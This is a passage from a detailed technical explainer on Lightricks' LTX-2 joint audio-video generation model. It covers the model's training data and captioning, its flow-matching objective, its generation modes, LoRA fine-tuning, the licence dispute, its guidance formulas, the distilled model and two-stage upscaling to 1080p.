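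A high weight also does not prove that the information had an effect. The block multiplies each weight by a value, which may be small, and then applies the gate, which the maps do not show. A bright patch on the lips could therefore contribute less to the voice than a dim patch elsewhere with a large value.

Attention in the chosen scenes might instead follow visible movement, regardless of its sound, because a moving vehicle and a talking face are usually the most active parts of a picture. A useful control would show a silent moving object next to a still one that makes a noise, such as a flag beside a radio. The maps also identify only places in selected frames, so they are weak evidence about timing to a fraction of a frame.

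A stronger test would disconnect the streams. Lightricks' code on Hugging Face can skip either direction of cross-attention in any chosen block, so researchers could generate the same clip from the same noise 48 times, switching off video-to-audio attention in a different block each time. They could then measure how far the "b" sound drifts from the moment the lips close. HaCohen and colleagues report no such experiment.

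### Tools and training that change the connection

Users can already try a simpler version of this test. The ComfyUI Wiki page *ltx2 attention tuner patch* documents an experimental add-on that adjusts the two directions of attention separately. Its video-to-audio setting runs from 0 to 100, with 1 as the normal strength. Setting it to 0 should remove the picture's direct influence on the sound, while higher values strengthen it. The highest settings are far outside the conditions the model was trained under, so they may damage the sound before they improve its timing. The documentation reports no measurements of synchronization.

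Hugging Face's *OmniNFT*, released in May 2026, offers additional weights for LTX-2 and LTX-2.3, trained with separate rewards for video, audio and the match between them. For each reward, the method calculates an advantage, which measures how much better or worse a clip did than expected. Separate advantages let training reinforce a clip's good picture while correcting its poor timing. Many reinforcement methods combine the rewards into one advantage, so a clip with beautiful rain and poor lip sync could score well overall, and training would reinforce both. OmniNFT changes how the model learns but keeps the connection between the streams.

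Other developers have worked on where a sound comes from. Hugging Face's *SpatialAV2AV* provides a version of LTX-2.3 trained further for spatial stereo, with an example in which the sound pans to the right. After generating the clip, the example program checks whether the left and right channels differ. They would also differ if the sound panned the wrong way, so passing this check does not show that the engine sound follows the bus across the screen.

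## How LTX-2 was trained and what Lightricks has disclosed

Cross-attention lets the audio and video streams exchange information, but the model has to learn from recorded clips that closed lips go with a "b" sound and a shutting door goes with a slam. Lightricks has published far more about the finished model than about this training.

### Adding sound to a silent model

The team started with a video transformer that could already produce silent clips, then added the audio stream and the layers that connect the two. In their conclusion, HaCohen and colleagues mention "progressive joint training" without explaining it. "Joint" presumably means that the team trained both streams together on the same clips. "Progressive" could mean that the clips became longer or sharper during training, or that the team trained the audio stream alone before updating the video weights too. The only separate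 stage they describe is a short one at the start that trained the text projection matrix.

It would make sense to connect the new audio stream gradually, because it begins with random weights and would at first pass meaningless values into a video stream that worked well without them. Developers often prevent this by setting the gates on new layers to zero and letting their values change during training. HaCohen and colleagues do not report whether they used this method.

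The training objective is flow matching, applied to both latents. HaCohen and colleagues do not write out the loss, but its natural form is

$$L = \big\|\hat{v}_x - (\varepsilon_x - x)\big\|^2 + \lambda\,\big\|\hat{v}_a - (\varepsilon_a - a)\big\|^2$$

where $x$ and $a$ are the clean video and audio latents, $\varepsilon_x$ and $\varepsilon_a$ are the noise mixed into them, and $\hat{v}_x$ and $\hat{v}_a$ are the predicted velocities. Each term is an average over all the numbers in its latent, and $\lambda$ sets how much errors in the sound count.

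The choice of $\lambda$ matters because only 2% of the bus-stop clip's tokens are audio. If training averaged the error over all tokens, garbled speech would barely increase the loss. With separate averages and $\lambda = 1$, sound and picture count equally, so each audio token has about 49 times the weight of a video token. The copy of Lightricks' trainer code on Hugging Face keeps separate targets for the two streams and combines them into one loss, but Lightricks has not published the weighting it used for LTX-2 itself.

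### Where the clips came from

HaCohen and colleagues trained LTX-2 on a subset of the LTX-Video dataset, choosing clips with "significant and informative audio components". They don't say how many clips they used or what rule they used to choose them. The rule matters because a street scene with a pop song laid over it has plenty of sound but would teach the model nothing about how a street sounds.

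The sources of the clips are only partly known. In December 2024, Shutterstock announced that Lightricks would use its HD and 4K video for the next update of LTX-Video. AI Blog Today's *Open-source AI video from Lightricks offers 4K, sound, and faster rendering* (2025) reported that the 13-billion-parameter LTX-Video was trained on licensed Getty and Shutterstock data. The blog is a weak source, although Shutterstock's announcement supports the part about Shutterstock. Neither account shows how much of this material was used for LTX-2. Stock footage often comes without sound, so it may make up a smaller share of the subset than of the full dataset.

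Lightricks also has not published the mix of sounds in the training data. On the LTX-2 model card, it warns that audio without speech may be of lower quality. A training set dominated by talking people could explain this, but so could other factors, such as the audio VAE.

### Why the captions contain every word

For LTX-2, the team built a new captioning system that describes both a clip's visuals and its sound. The captions include exact transcripts, labels for speaker, language and accent, and descriptions of camera movement, lighting, behaviour, music and ambient sound.

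The caption "A woman talks at a bus stop in the rain" leaves her speech as open as her mouth movements. If $w$ stands for the words she speaks and the caption $c$ omits them, the model learns the distribution of the sound $a$ as

$$p(a \mid c) = \sum_w p(w \mid c)\,p(a \mid w, c)$$

This is a mixture of everything a woman at a bus stop might say. A model trained this way could produce convincing speech, or at least babble that sounds like speech. But a user who typed "The last bus has gone" would have little influence on it, because no training example would have connected written words to spoken ones.

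With a transcript in the caption, $w$ is part of $c$ and only one term of the sum remains. The model can reduce its error on the audio tokens by using the text features for "bus" when the woman says that word. It must do the same to generate speech for a line in a user's prompt. Accent labels work similarly. Without them, Irish voices would still occur in the training data, but the word "Irish" in a prompt would do little to produce them.

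Captions need to mention music and background noise partly so that users can leave them out of the videos they generate. If many training clips contained music that their captions did not mention, the model would learn to add music that nobody requested.

HaCohen and colleagues do not name the models used in the captioning system or report how often it makes mistakes. A caption that assigns a line to the wrong person trains the transformer to do the same. Such errors may be one reason LTX-2 sometimes confuses speakers, besides the lack of spatial positions in cross-attention.

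### Sound for a given video, and video for a given sound

The video and audio latents can have different noise levels, $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_a$. The best prediction for the video is still an average velocity, but the average now depends on both latents and the text:

$$\hat{v}_x \approx \mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon_x - x \;\big|\; x_{\sigma_x},\, a_{\sigma_a},\, c\big]$$

The audio latent is pure noise when $\sigma_a$ is 1, so it contains no information about the picture. It is the clean recording when $\sigma_a$ is 0, and the prediction then depends on it. If the program keeps $\sigma_a$ at 0 while $\sigma_x$ falls from 1 to 0, the transformer generates a video to fit the recording. Swapping $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_x$ produces a soundtrack for a finished video.

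If an actor has recorded "The last bus has gone", the audio VAE turns the recording into tokens, which the program leaves unchanged at every step. The "b" therefore stays at 1.83 seconds, and the woman's lips have to close for it at that moment. If the input is instead silent footage of a slamming car door, the picture stays fixed and the sound has to match the moment the door shuts.

This works well only if the model was trained on latents with unequal noise levels. Otherwise, a clean voice paired with a very noisy picture would be unlike its training inputs. HaCohen and colleagues designed the AdaLN connection partly for cases where the noise levels differ, which suggests that such cases occurred in training. They do not explain how they chose the two levels, and they publish no test of either mode.

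Lightricks' trainer, a program for adapting the model to new data, uses the same method. According to LTX's *Training Modes*, a fixed signal has noise level 0 and adds nothing to the loss. LTX calls such a signal "frozen", meaning that the data is fixed. The weights of the stream that processes it can still change, because the other stream's loss depends on them through cross-attention.

| Mode | Video | Sound | User supplies, besides the prompt |
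|---|---|---|---|
| Text to video | generated | generated | nothing |
| Image to video | generated | generated | first frame |
| Audio to video | generated | fixed | soundtrack |
| Video to audio (foley) | fixed | generated | finished video |
| Text to audio | none | generated | nothing |
| Video inpainting | partly generated | generated | video and mask |
| Audio inpainting | none | partly generated | recording and mask |

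Inpainting applies the same idea to individual tokens. A token with a mask value $m$ of 1 stays clean, and the model generates a token with a value of 0 from scratch. Between these values, the token's noise level decreases linearly as $m$ increases, so $\sigma_{\text{token}} = (1-m)\,\sigma$. For example, when $\sigma$ is 0.8, a token with a mask value of 0.25 has a noise level of 0.6.

Most of these modes came months after the model, in a trainer upgrade that LTX dates to 17 June 2026. In announcing it, LTX acknowledged that the earlier trainer had shipped with only text-to-video and video-to-video training. Users who wanted to train for anything else had to write their own code.

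Lightricks' support for running the two cross-modal modes was also uneven. In March 2026, its code repository listed a dedicated pipeline for audio-to-video but none for video-to-audio. LTX now directs users who have trained a foley model to its general text-and-image pipelines.

### What users can fine-tune

Most users train a low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and adds a small correction to selected matrices:

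$$M' = M + BA$$

A square matrix $M$ in the video stream has 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million. If $B$ is 4,096 by 32 and $A$ is 32 by 4,096, together they have 262,144 weights, 1.6% as many as $M$. The user can store this correction as a separate file and add it to the model when needed. Lightricks estimates that training a LoRA for a motion, a style or a person's look and voice can take less than an hour in many settings.

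For any mode with both video and audio, LTX recommends that a LoRA add corrections to both streams and to the cross-attention between them. A LoRA that corrects only the video stream could teach the model what a particular actor looks like, but could not directly change how the audio stream uses the video of the actor's mouth.

An in-context LoRA (IC-LoRA) learns from pairs of clips, such as a blurred video and its sharp original. The trainer adds the reference clip's noise-free tokens to the sequence, and the model attends to them while generating the other clip. For the bus-stop clip, a full-size reference doubles the number of video tokens to 12,288 and quadruples the number of token pairs in self-attention. A reference at half the width and height adds 1,536 tokens and increases the number of pairs by about 56%. The upgraded trainer can also use reference sound, for example to convert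 one voice into another.

LTX's *Quick Start* recommends a graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory for LoRA training and offers a reduced configuration for cards with 32 gigabytes. Full fine-tuning, which changes every weight in the transformer, needs about four to eight H100 cards with 80 gigabytes each. It has to store the weights, their gradients and the two running averages a typical optimizer keeps for each weight, which already take up about 152 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

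Even full fine-tuning leaves LTX-2's VAEs and Gemma unchanged, because the trainer converts all clips into latents and all captions into text features before training starts. For example, if the video VAE blurs the small lettering on a company's packaging, training on more footage of the packaging will not fix the blur.

### What is public and what is missing

LTX's *Overview* describes the trainer as the same toolkit the company uses for its production models. But the trainer requires a finished checkpoint, and Lightricks has not released the data or settings that produced the original. So other developers can run LTX-2, inspect its weights and adapt it, but they cannot repeat its training.

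| Subject | Published | Missing from the paper, model card and trainer guides |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Weights, configuration files, inference code | |
| Training code | Trainer for existing checkpoints | Recipe for the original run |
| Data | "Subset" of the LTX-Video dataset | Size, sources, selection rule |
| Captions | Description of their contents | Captioning models, error rates |
| Method | Flow matching, short first stage | Later stages, schedules, loss weights |
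| Computing power | | Hardware and hours used |
| Tests of the design | | Ablations |
| Human comparisons | General conclusions | Scores, number of viewers |

Lightricks promised more at the launch, when GamesBeat listed "benchmarks, test suites, and training insights" among the contents of the release and Johnson directed readers to GitHub and Hugging Face for benchmarks. The repository's overview lists three packages, for the core model, the pipelines and the trainer, but no benchmark suite.

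LTX-2's predecessor, LTX-Video, had similar gaps in disclosure. The European Open Source AI Index, in its entry *LTX-Video*, credits Lightricks with open weights and well-documented code but reports finding no explicit description of data sources and little about the training setup. One line of the entry wrongly attributes the model to Alibaba Cloud.

The missing ablations and data make it hard to explain LTX-2's results. If its lip sync is better than a competitor's, the cause could be the two-stream design, the transcripts or more clips of people talking in the training data.

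### The licence and the argument over "open source"

Lightricks' *LTX-2 Community License Agreement* (2026) lets individuals and smaller companies use, change and share the model for free, including for commercial work. Any entity with annual revenue of at least $10 million, including the revenue of subsidiaries and affiliates under common control, needs a paid licence. A larger company that uses the model commercially without paying owes the normal fee plus damages of twice that amount.

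The threshold in the agreement is based on annual revenue, and LTX confirms that this means the total for the whole company. GamesBeat described it as annual recurring revenue, which usually means income from subscriptions and similar contracts. Under the agreement, a studio with $12 million in revenue would have to pay even if only $3 million of it came from subscriptions.

How the license applies to universities is less clear. GamesBeat reported that academic research was free, but the agreement contains no such exemption, and its definition of an entity is broad enough to include a university. In *Clarification on LTX-2 Community License applicability to a public university*, a user in Japan asked whether the threshold applies to non-commercial research at a public institution.

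The agreement also bars people from using the model to impersonate someone without consent, provide medical advice or, without a separate licence, build a product that competes with Lightricks. Lightricks claims no rights in the clips people generate, but anyone who posts the bus-stop scene must make clear that a machine generated it. Modified versions of the model must carry the same terms.

"Open weights" describes LTX-2 more accurately than "fully open source", the term Lightricks uses. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely used definition of open source, does not accept licences that discriminate against groups of users or fields of use, and the LTX-2 agreement does both. ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of software licences, classifies the agreement as "Proprietary Free". Johnson called the model "fully inspectable", which it is not without the training data.

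### What Lightricks says about LTX-2.5

In its documentation for LTX-2.5, LTX mentions a larger, more heavily filtered dataset and additional training with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates clips and learns from scores for them. LTX does not disclose the dataset's size or what the scores measured. They may have rewarded lip sync, attractive pictures or both, so it is unclear whether this training was meant to improve synchronization. The LTX-2.5 model card still cites the LTX-2 paper, which does not cover reinforcement learning.

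LTX also advertises "more permissive licensing", with fewer restrictive third-party dependencies. However, Lightricks now requires users to share contact details before downloading the weights, and warns that passing a fine-tuned model to someone else may require a paid licence. The January agreement lets users who qualify for free use distribute fine-tuned versions under its terms at no charge.

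## How the model denoises both latents and uses guidance

To generate the bus-stop clip, the program runs the transformer a few dozen times and moves both latents a little closer to clean data after each run. The transformer's unmodified predictions tend to follow the prompt loosely, so the program also exaggerates them, a technique called guidance.

### The generation loop

The steps below follow the pipeline that Hugging Face (2025) wrote for its Diffusers library. The update rule comes from the copy of Lightricks' core code on Hugging Face.

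1. The program fills the video latent and the audio latent with random numbers.

2. It builds the noise schedule, a list of noise levels that starts at 1 and ends at 0. Both latents use the same list.

3. It passes both latents, both text contexts and the current noise level $\sigma$ to the transformer, which returns a velocity $v$ for each latent.

4. It converts each velocity into an estimate of the clean latent:

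$$\hat{x}_0 = x_\sigma - \sigma v$$

5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 with deliberately weakened versions of the model and combines the estimates. This is the guidance step.

6. It moves each latent to the next noise level $\sigma'$ along a straight line, which is called an Euler step:

$$x_{\sigma'} = x_\sigma + (\sigma' - \sigma)\,\frac{x_\sigma - \hat{x}_0}{\sigma}$$

7. It returns to step 3 until the noise level is 0, then passes the latents to the decoders.

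In the earlier denoising example, the latent number was −0.25 at noise level 0.75, with a velocity of −3. Its clean estimate is −0.25 − 0.75 × (−3) = 2. The step to noise level 0.5 moves the number a third of the way to this estimate, from −0.25 to 0.5.

The noise levels are unevenly spaced. Diffusers starts with even spacing and then shifts every level upwards. The usual formula for this is

$$\sigma_{\text{shifted}} = \frac{e^{\mu}}{e^{\mu} + 1/\sigma - 1}$$

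with $\mu = 2.05$ for LTX-2. The program then stretches the list so that the last level before 0 is 0.1. In a run of 30 steps, the noise level is still 0.87 after step 15. Half of the work therefore goes into the noisiest eighth of the range, where the positions of the woman and the shelter and the rough timing of her sentence take shape.

A larger latent can need a larger shift, because many neighbouring tokens repeat the same broad layout and hiding it takes more noise. Lightricks describes the schedule as adapting to the token count, and ComfyUI calculates it that way. But Lightricks' reference program always uses the value for 4,096 tokens, according to Hugging Face's *Fix LTX-2.3 pipeline quality issues and add parity notes*. Diffusers had been using the real count, which for a clip of 6,144 tokens would leave the noise level at 0.92 after half the steps instead of 0.87. Hugging Face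 listed this among the errors that reduced quality.

### What guidance does

The words "Irish accent" in a prompt may only slightly shift the average that the transformer predicts from very noisy latents. Training also penalizes a model for leaving out any kind of clip in its data, including kinds too rare for it to learn to generate well. Without guidance, a model therefore produces some clips that match the prompt poorly or look wrong.

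The standard remedy, classifier-free guidance, uses two predictions at every step, one with the prompt and one without it. The difference between them is the prompt's contribution, and the program adds a multiple of it to the prediction made with the prompt. If the clean estimate for one number is 2.0 with the prompt and 1.6 without it, the prompt contributes 0.4. With a weight of 3, the guided estimate is 2.0 + 3 × 0.4 = 3.2.

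This goes beyond anything the model predicted, and too much of it does harm. The clips become less varied, and pictures can become oversaturated.

### One term for the text and one for the other stream

In LTX-2, each stream depends on the prompt and on the other stream. HaCohen and colleagues therefore use two guidance terms:

$$\hat{\mathcal{M}}(x,t,m) = \mathcal{M}(x,t,m) + s_t\big[\mathcal{M}(x,t,m) - \mathcal{M}(x,\varnothing,m)\big] + s_m\big[\mathcal{M}(x,t,m) - \mathcal{M}(x,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

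Here $\mathcal{M}$ is one stream's prediction, $x$ is its own latent, $t$ is the text, $m$ is the other stream's features, and $\varnothing$ marks a missing input. The weight $s_t$ sets the strength of text guidance, and $s_m$ sets that of cross-modal guidance.

Suppose the video stream's estimate for one number is 2.0 with everything connected, 1.6 without the text and 1.9 without the sound. With both weights at 3, the result is

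$$2.0 + 3 \times 0.4 + 3 \times 0.1 = 3.5$$

The next step to noise level 0.5 then takes the latent number from −0.25 to 1.0, instead of to 0.5 without guidance.

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of where the two terms lead. The ratio of $p(x \mid t, m)$ to $p(x \mid m)$ is proportional to $p(t \mid x, m)$, the probability of the prompt given the picture and sound. Applying the same rule to the second term, guidance steers each latent towards high values of

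$$p(x \mid t,m)\; p(t \mid x,m)^{s_t}\; p(m \mid x,t)^{s_m}$$

The product shows the effect of each weight, although the program does not sample from it exactly. A higher $s_t$ favours pictures that make the prompt easier to guess, and a higher $s_m$ favours pictures that make the sound easier to guess. For example, a higher $s_m$ favours a mouth that clearly closes for the "b" in "bus" over one that stays half open.

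The prediction "without text" often uses a negative prompt, a list of things the user does not want. The examples in the Diffusers documentation list flaws such as "motion smear" and "fused fingers", so text guidance there also pushes the clip away from them.

### Why the sound gets more text guidance

HaCohen and colleagues set the cross-modal weight to 3 in both streams for all the results in their paper, but set the text weight to 3 for video and 7 for audio. They do not explain why audio needs more than twice as much text guidance.

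Speech is one likely reason. Wet pavement can look many ways and still fit the prompt, but only a narrow range of sounds counts as the word "bus". Averaging several possible pronunciations and timings produces a mumble. Strong text guidance favours speech clear enough for a listener to make out the words.

The video stream may also tolerate strong guidance less well. Lightricks warns in its guide, *LTX-2 Pipelines*, that a high text weight can make motion less natural. Strong guidance can cause audio clipping, a distortion that occurs when a signal exceeds the range that can be stored.

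The two numbers are also not directly comparable. The video and audio latents come from unrelated VAEs, and removing the prompt may change the audio prediction less than the video prediction, in which case audio would need a larger weight to get a similar effect. HaCohen and colleagues publish no test of other weights, so they probably chose 7 by trial and error.

### Guidance from the other stream

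To predict each stream without the other, the program runs the transformer with audio-video cross-attention switched off in all 48 blocks. Both streams still receive the prompt. A single pass produces both the video and audio predictions.

At 1.75 seconds into the bus-stop clip, the isolated video stream has the words but not their timing in the audio, so its estimate of the mouth is a blend of several positions. With cross-attention on, the estimate moves towards closed lips. Cross-modal guidance enlarges this movement, so the lips close more firmly on the "b".

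The guidance term can only strengthen an influence that one stream already has on the other, so it helps little in the first few steps, when each latent is almost pure noise and has little information the other stream could use. It can also strengthen mistakes, so if the voice has started to move the wrong person's lips, a higher $s_m$ makes them move more.

HaCohen and colleagues write that a higher $s_m$ improved synchronization and made the sound and picture match better in meaning. They don't report any measurements, the number of clips or the range of weights they tried. Researchers could easily test this by changing only the weight, keeping the prompt, starting noise and model the same, and measuring the delay between lips and voice at each setting.

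Lightricks' advice on the cross-modal guidance setting varies. It recommends a value such as 3 for clips with sound. LTX, in its ComfyUI documentation, recommends high values for lip sync and rhythmic action, and lower ones for looser, more natural movement. But LTX also warns in its troubleshooting notes that high values can break a clip, and suggests a baseline of 1 for "balanced speed and consistency", which turns cross-modal guidance off in this software.

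### Spatio-temporal guidance

The released software adds a third kind of guidance, spatio-temporal guidance (STG), that is not in the paper's formula. STG compares the normal prediction with one from a slightly degraded model, in which self-attention is switched off in a single block. In that block, each token keeps its own value instead of receiving a weighted average of all the tokens' values.

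In that block, the token for the front of the departing bus receives no information from the token for its rear, so the bus in the damaged prediction is more likely to bend or break apart as it moves. STG pushes the clip away from this prediction. In a January 2026 post, LTX says that STG reduces visual flaws, especially the breakup of rigid objects, but gives no measurements.

LTX recommends block 29 for LTX-2. The code counts from 0, so this is the thirtieth of 48 blocks, although Lightricks' pipeline guide calls it the last. For LTX-2.3, the Diffusers documentation recommends block 28. None of these sources explains the choice of block. It is unclear whether the clips that HaCohen and colleagues evaluated used STG.

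### The same number can mean two strengths

In the paper's formula, a weight of 0 switches a term off. Lightricks' code on Hugging Face and the Diffusers library use a different convention for text and cross-modal guidance:

$$\hat{x}_0 = c + (g_t - 1)(c - u_t) + (g_m - 1)(c - u_m) + g_s\,(c - u_s)$$

Here $c$ is the normal estimate, $u_t$ is the estimate without text, $u_m$ is the estimate without the other stream, and $u_s$ is the estimate with damaged self-attention. The weights $g_t$ and $g_m$ have no effect at 1, and the STG weight $g_s$ has no effect at 0.

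| Guidance | Published weight (video / audio) | Multiple added under the paper's formula | Multiple added by the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 3 / 7 | 3 / 7 | 2 / 6 |
| Cross-modal | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 2 / 2 |
| Spatio-temporal | 1 / 1 | not included | 1 / 1 |

In the earlier example, text and cross-modal weights of 3 give 3.5 under the paper's formula but 2.0 + 2 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.1 = 3.0 in the code. Both conventions are common. Hugging Face notes that the original paper on classifier-free guidance used the one in which a weight of 0 turns guidance off. Lightricks' program subtracts 1 from each weight, according to the change log by yiyi, in *[LTX-2.3] Fix bf16 parity between diffusers and reference implementation*.

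The LTX-2 paper probably combines the original formula with settings taken from the code, since Lightricks' example configuration contains the same weights of 3, 7 and 3. If so, the paper's results used multipliers of 2 and 6 for text and 2 for the other stream. Using the printed formula with the printed weights would then give stronger guidance than Lightricks used.

The code also has a correction for over-strong guidance. It compares the spread (standard deviation) of the guided estimate with that of the normal one and shrinks the guided estimate accordingly:

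$$\hat{x}_0 \leftarrow \hat{x}_0\left(r\,\frac{\text{std}(c)}{\text{std}(\hat{x}_0)} + 1 - r\right)$$

Lightricks' example sets $r$ to 0.7. If guidance has raised the spread from 1.0 to 1.4, the factor is 0.7 × 0.714 + 0.3 = 0.8, and the spread falls to 1.12. Rescaling helps prevent oversaturated colours while keeping part of the added contrast.

### Four passes for every step

With all three kinds of guidance on, each step needs four passes through the transformer:

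1. a normal pass with the prompt
2. a pass with the negative prompt or no text
3. a pass with self-attention switched off in one block
4. a pass with the two streams disconnected

Diffusers processes the first two passes together as a batch, but both still have to be computed. The fourth pass takes slightly less computation than the others because it skips the joint layers. Guidance almost quadruples the computation per step.

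Users can speed up generation by skipping some of the computation. LTX describes a setting that processes the video at every step and the sound at every other step, and says this doubles the speed. That seems unlikely for LTX-2, because the audio stream and the joint layers together make up only about a tenth of the computation in a step, so skipping half of that would save around a twentieth of the total. Turning off one kind of guidance for both streams saves far more, because it removes a whole pass through the model from every step.

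Better step rules can also reduce the number of steps. Each Euler step moves in a straight line, although the path from noise to data bends. Lightricks offers a method called gradient estimation, which uses the change in velocity between steps to correct for some of the bend. The company says this cuts 40 steps to 20 to 30 with no loss of quality. Another option is a second-order sampler, which also corrects for the bend but adds some new noise along the way.

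### The distilled model

The distilled model needs far less computation because it takes eight steps and uses no guidance. The pass counts in the table are for the first, low-resolution stage of generation.

| | Full model, Lightricks' example | Full model, Diffusers default | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 40 | 30 | 8 |
| Passes per step | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Total passes | 160 | 120 | 8 |

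Its noise schedule is fixed. The Hugging Face user salmankhanpm posted a copy of the settings, which list these eight levels before the final 0:

$$1,\; 0.99375,\; 0.9875,\; 0.98125,\; 0.975,\; 0.909375,\; 0.725,\; 0.421875$$

The distilled model's first four steps lower the noise level by only 0.025 in total. Its last step goes from 0.42 to 0, while the full model's last step starts at 0.1. A network that predicts an average of all plausible clips would probably produce a blurry result from such a long final step. The distilled model must therefore have learned to predict one sharp clip earlier.

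Developers usually distill a model by training a copy, called the student, to match in one step what the original model, the teacher, does in several. If the teacher uses guidance, the student learns to produce guided results in a single pass. Some methods also train the student against a discriminator, as in a GAN. Lightricks has not said which method it used. HaCohen and colleagues do not discuss distillation, and Lightricks describes the distilled model in the model card only as "8 steps, CFG=1", where CFG stands for classifier-free guidance.

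Lightricks also offers the distillation as a LoRA for the full model. The number 384 in the file name is probably its rank, the inner dimension of the two matrices that form the correction. At that rank, the correction to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix in the video stream has 3.1 million weights, 19% as many as the matrix itself. A LoRA of rank 32 would have one-twelfth as many, which suggests that learning to work in eight steps changes the model much more than learning a new style does. The usual high-resolution pipeline for the full model also uses this LoRA in its second stage.

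The distilled model has no guidance controls, so users cannot raise the cross-modal weight when the lips lag behind the voice, and negative prompts have no effect. Users should also keep to its fixed schedule. The Diffusers documentation for the distilled version of LTX-2.5 warns that setting the number of steps instead produces a generic schedule and lowers quality without an error message.

Lightricks has published no comparison of the distilled and full models, so it is unknown how much quality the distilled model loses. Its guide describes the distilled pipeline as the fastest, with "good quality", and recommends the full model for production work. LTX provides a sampler that keeps latent values in a normal range to prevent oversaturated pictures and distorted sound. The sampler is designed for the distilled model's eight-step schedule, so the distilled model probably shows these faults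 at least sometimes.

Diffusers now loads the distilled version of LTX-2.5 by default, although the download also includes the full transformer. To adjust guidance, users have to load the full transformer separately, change the noise schedule and go back to 30 steps.

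## How the output reaches 1080p and 4K

Generating one clip with the full model takes 160 passes through the transformer, and each pass takes far more computation when the picture is large. LTX-2 therefore generates a clip at low resolution and enlarges it while it is still a latent. HaCohen and colleagues call this "multi-scale, multi-tile inference". The pipelines Lightricks released use multiple scales but not tiles.

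### From half a megapixel to 1080p

The base clip has about 0.5 megapixels. Lightricks' *Two-Stage Distilled*, a guide to a sample ComfyUI workflow for LTX-2.3, sets it to 960 by 544 pixels. That size also suits LTX-2, which uses the same blocks of 32 by 32 pixels. Each latent frame has 30 × 17 = 510 tokens, so the bus-stop clip's 121 frames, compressed to 16 latent frames, become 16 × 510 = 8,160 video tokens. This stage determines where the woman stands, how she moves and when she speaks.

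A separate network, the latent upscaler, then enlarges the video latent. The paper doesn't give the scaling factor, but the upscaler that Lightricks published with the weights doubles width and height. The latent grows to 60 by 34 positions per frame, which decode to 1920 by 1088 pixels. The height is 1088 rather than 1080 because it must be a multiple of 32. Users who need standard 1080p can crop the eight extra rows.

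Enlarging the latent directly avoids decoding and re-encoding it with the VAE, which would lose detail. But in Diffusers the upscaler receives only the video latent, without the prompt or the sound, so nothing in its input indicates that a blurry patch under the umbrella should be a mouth forming a "b". The upscaler doesn't change the number of frames, so the video keeps its timing relative to the soundtrack.

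The transformer then adds the missing detail at the larger size. The video now has 32,640 tokens, four times as many as before, so self-attention compares 16 times as many pairs. Three passes at this size make about 3.2 billion comparisons per attention head in each block, while the 160 passes at the base size make 10.7 billion. Running all 160 passes at the larger size would take 170 billion.

### The released two-stage pipelines

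The January 2026 version of Lightricks' pipeline guide recommends a two-stage pipeline for production. The first stage runs the full model with guidance, and the second enlarges the result and refines it with the distilled LoRA. A one-stage pipeline, which typically produces video at 768 by 512 pixels, is meant mainly for learning and quick tests.

A clean latent leaves a diffusion model nothing to remove, so the program first mixes noise back into the enlarged one:

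$$x = 0.090625\,x_{\text{up}} + 0.909375\,\varepsilon$$

Here $x_{\text{up}}$ is the enlarged latent and $\varepsilon$ is fresh noise. Three steps then lower the noise level to 0.725, 0.421875 and 0. According to the settings salmankhanpm posted, these steps start at the last three of the distilled model's eight starting noise levels. Each step needs only one pass because this stage uses no guidance.

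A latent with 91% noise can still preserve the composition because the transformer can combine many numbers. In any one number, the picture is only a tenth as strong as the noise, but averaging 100 independent noise values shrinks the noise by a factor of √100 = 10. The transformer can therefore still detect anything that spreads over a hundred or so similar numbers, as the wall of the bus shelter easily does. The woman's lips cover a few tokens and change within a fraction of a second, so the transformer probably redraws much of their shape.

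Lightricks' guide lists four steps for the second stage of the distilled pipeline, while Diffusers and the ComfyUI workflow use three. The guide's count may include the final 0 in the noise schedule. The distilled LoRA's strength is 0.6 or 0.8 in the guide's examples and 1.0 in the Diffusers documentation, and neither source explains why.

Users also have to check whether the size they enter in a program is for the base clip or the final output. In the Diffusers example for LTX-2, 768 by 512 is the size of the base clip, and the result is twice as wide and high. Good First Issue's *Align and expand official LTX-2 / LTX-2.3 pipeline support* (2026), a work plan by programmers adding Lightricks' pipelines to other software, treats the requested size as that of the final output. If the work plan is right, Lightricks' own image-to-video example, which requests 768 by 512, has a base clip of only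 384 by 256, about a fifth of the pixels that HaCohen and colleagues recommend.

The upscaler only works with the latent space it was trained for. LTX-2.3 has a new video VAE, so it came with its own upscalers, including one that enlarges by a factor of 1.5. LTX-2.5 reuses LTX-2.3's 2× upscaler, according to Lightricks' *Two-Stage Generation*. This reuse suggests that the two models' latents are still close.

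### What happens to the sound

The audio latent has no width or height to enlarge, but it can still change in the second stage. Diffusers passes it to the transformer along with the enlarged video latent. According to the documentation for LTX-2.5, the program adds noise to both latents, up to the same level of 0.909. The transformer then partly regenerates the woman's voice while it redraws her lips, and cross-attention can keep the two synchronized.

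Good First Issue describes a different arrangement, in which Lightricks' standard pipeline keeps the sound from the first stage and only the fully distilled pipeline returns the sound from the second. Keeping the first-stage sound in the standard pipeline makes sense for quality, since that stage runs 40 steps on the voice with strong text guidance, while the second would run three with no text guidance.

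The second stage could affect lip sync. If it adds noise to the audio and the program later discards that version, the refined lip movements will follow a slightly different voice from the one the viewer hears. Holding the original audio latent fixed during refinement would prevent this. The work plan does not specify which approach the program uses.

The pipeline for existing recordings avoids the problem. Lightricks says this pipeline keeps the audio latent fixed through both stages and puts the original recording in the finished file.

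### Refinement in tiles

HaCohen and colleagues split the enlarged latent into overlapping tiles, in space and time, so that refinement fits in a graphics card's memory. They do not give the size of the tiles or the overlap. If two tiles covered the left and right of the picture, each 32 positions wide with an overlap of 4, each would contain 32 × 34 × 16 = 17,408 tokens, about half the full number. Self-attention over the two tiles would take 43% fewer comparisons in total than over the whole latent.

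Lightricks does not describe any of the five pipelines in its January guide as tiled, or any of the eight listed in its repository in March 2026. The Diffusers example refines the whole latent at once. In these programs, the VAE can decode the video in tiles, but only after the transformer has finished.

Lightricks' add-on for ComfyUI includes tools that denoise in tiles. According to Lightricks, one of them processes overlapping tiles at every step on one shared latent with shared noise, and is meant for use with an IC-LoRA. Users can build a tiled workflow with these tools, but Lightricks did not release the paper's own procedure as a ready-made pipeline.

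In the paper's version, the transformer refines each tile independently, and the program blends them afterwards. The usual way to blend is a weighted average:

$$x = w\,x_{\text{left}} + (1-w)\,x_{\text{right}}$$

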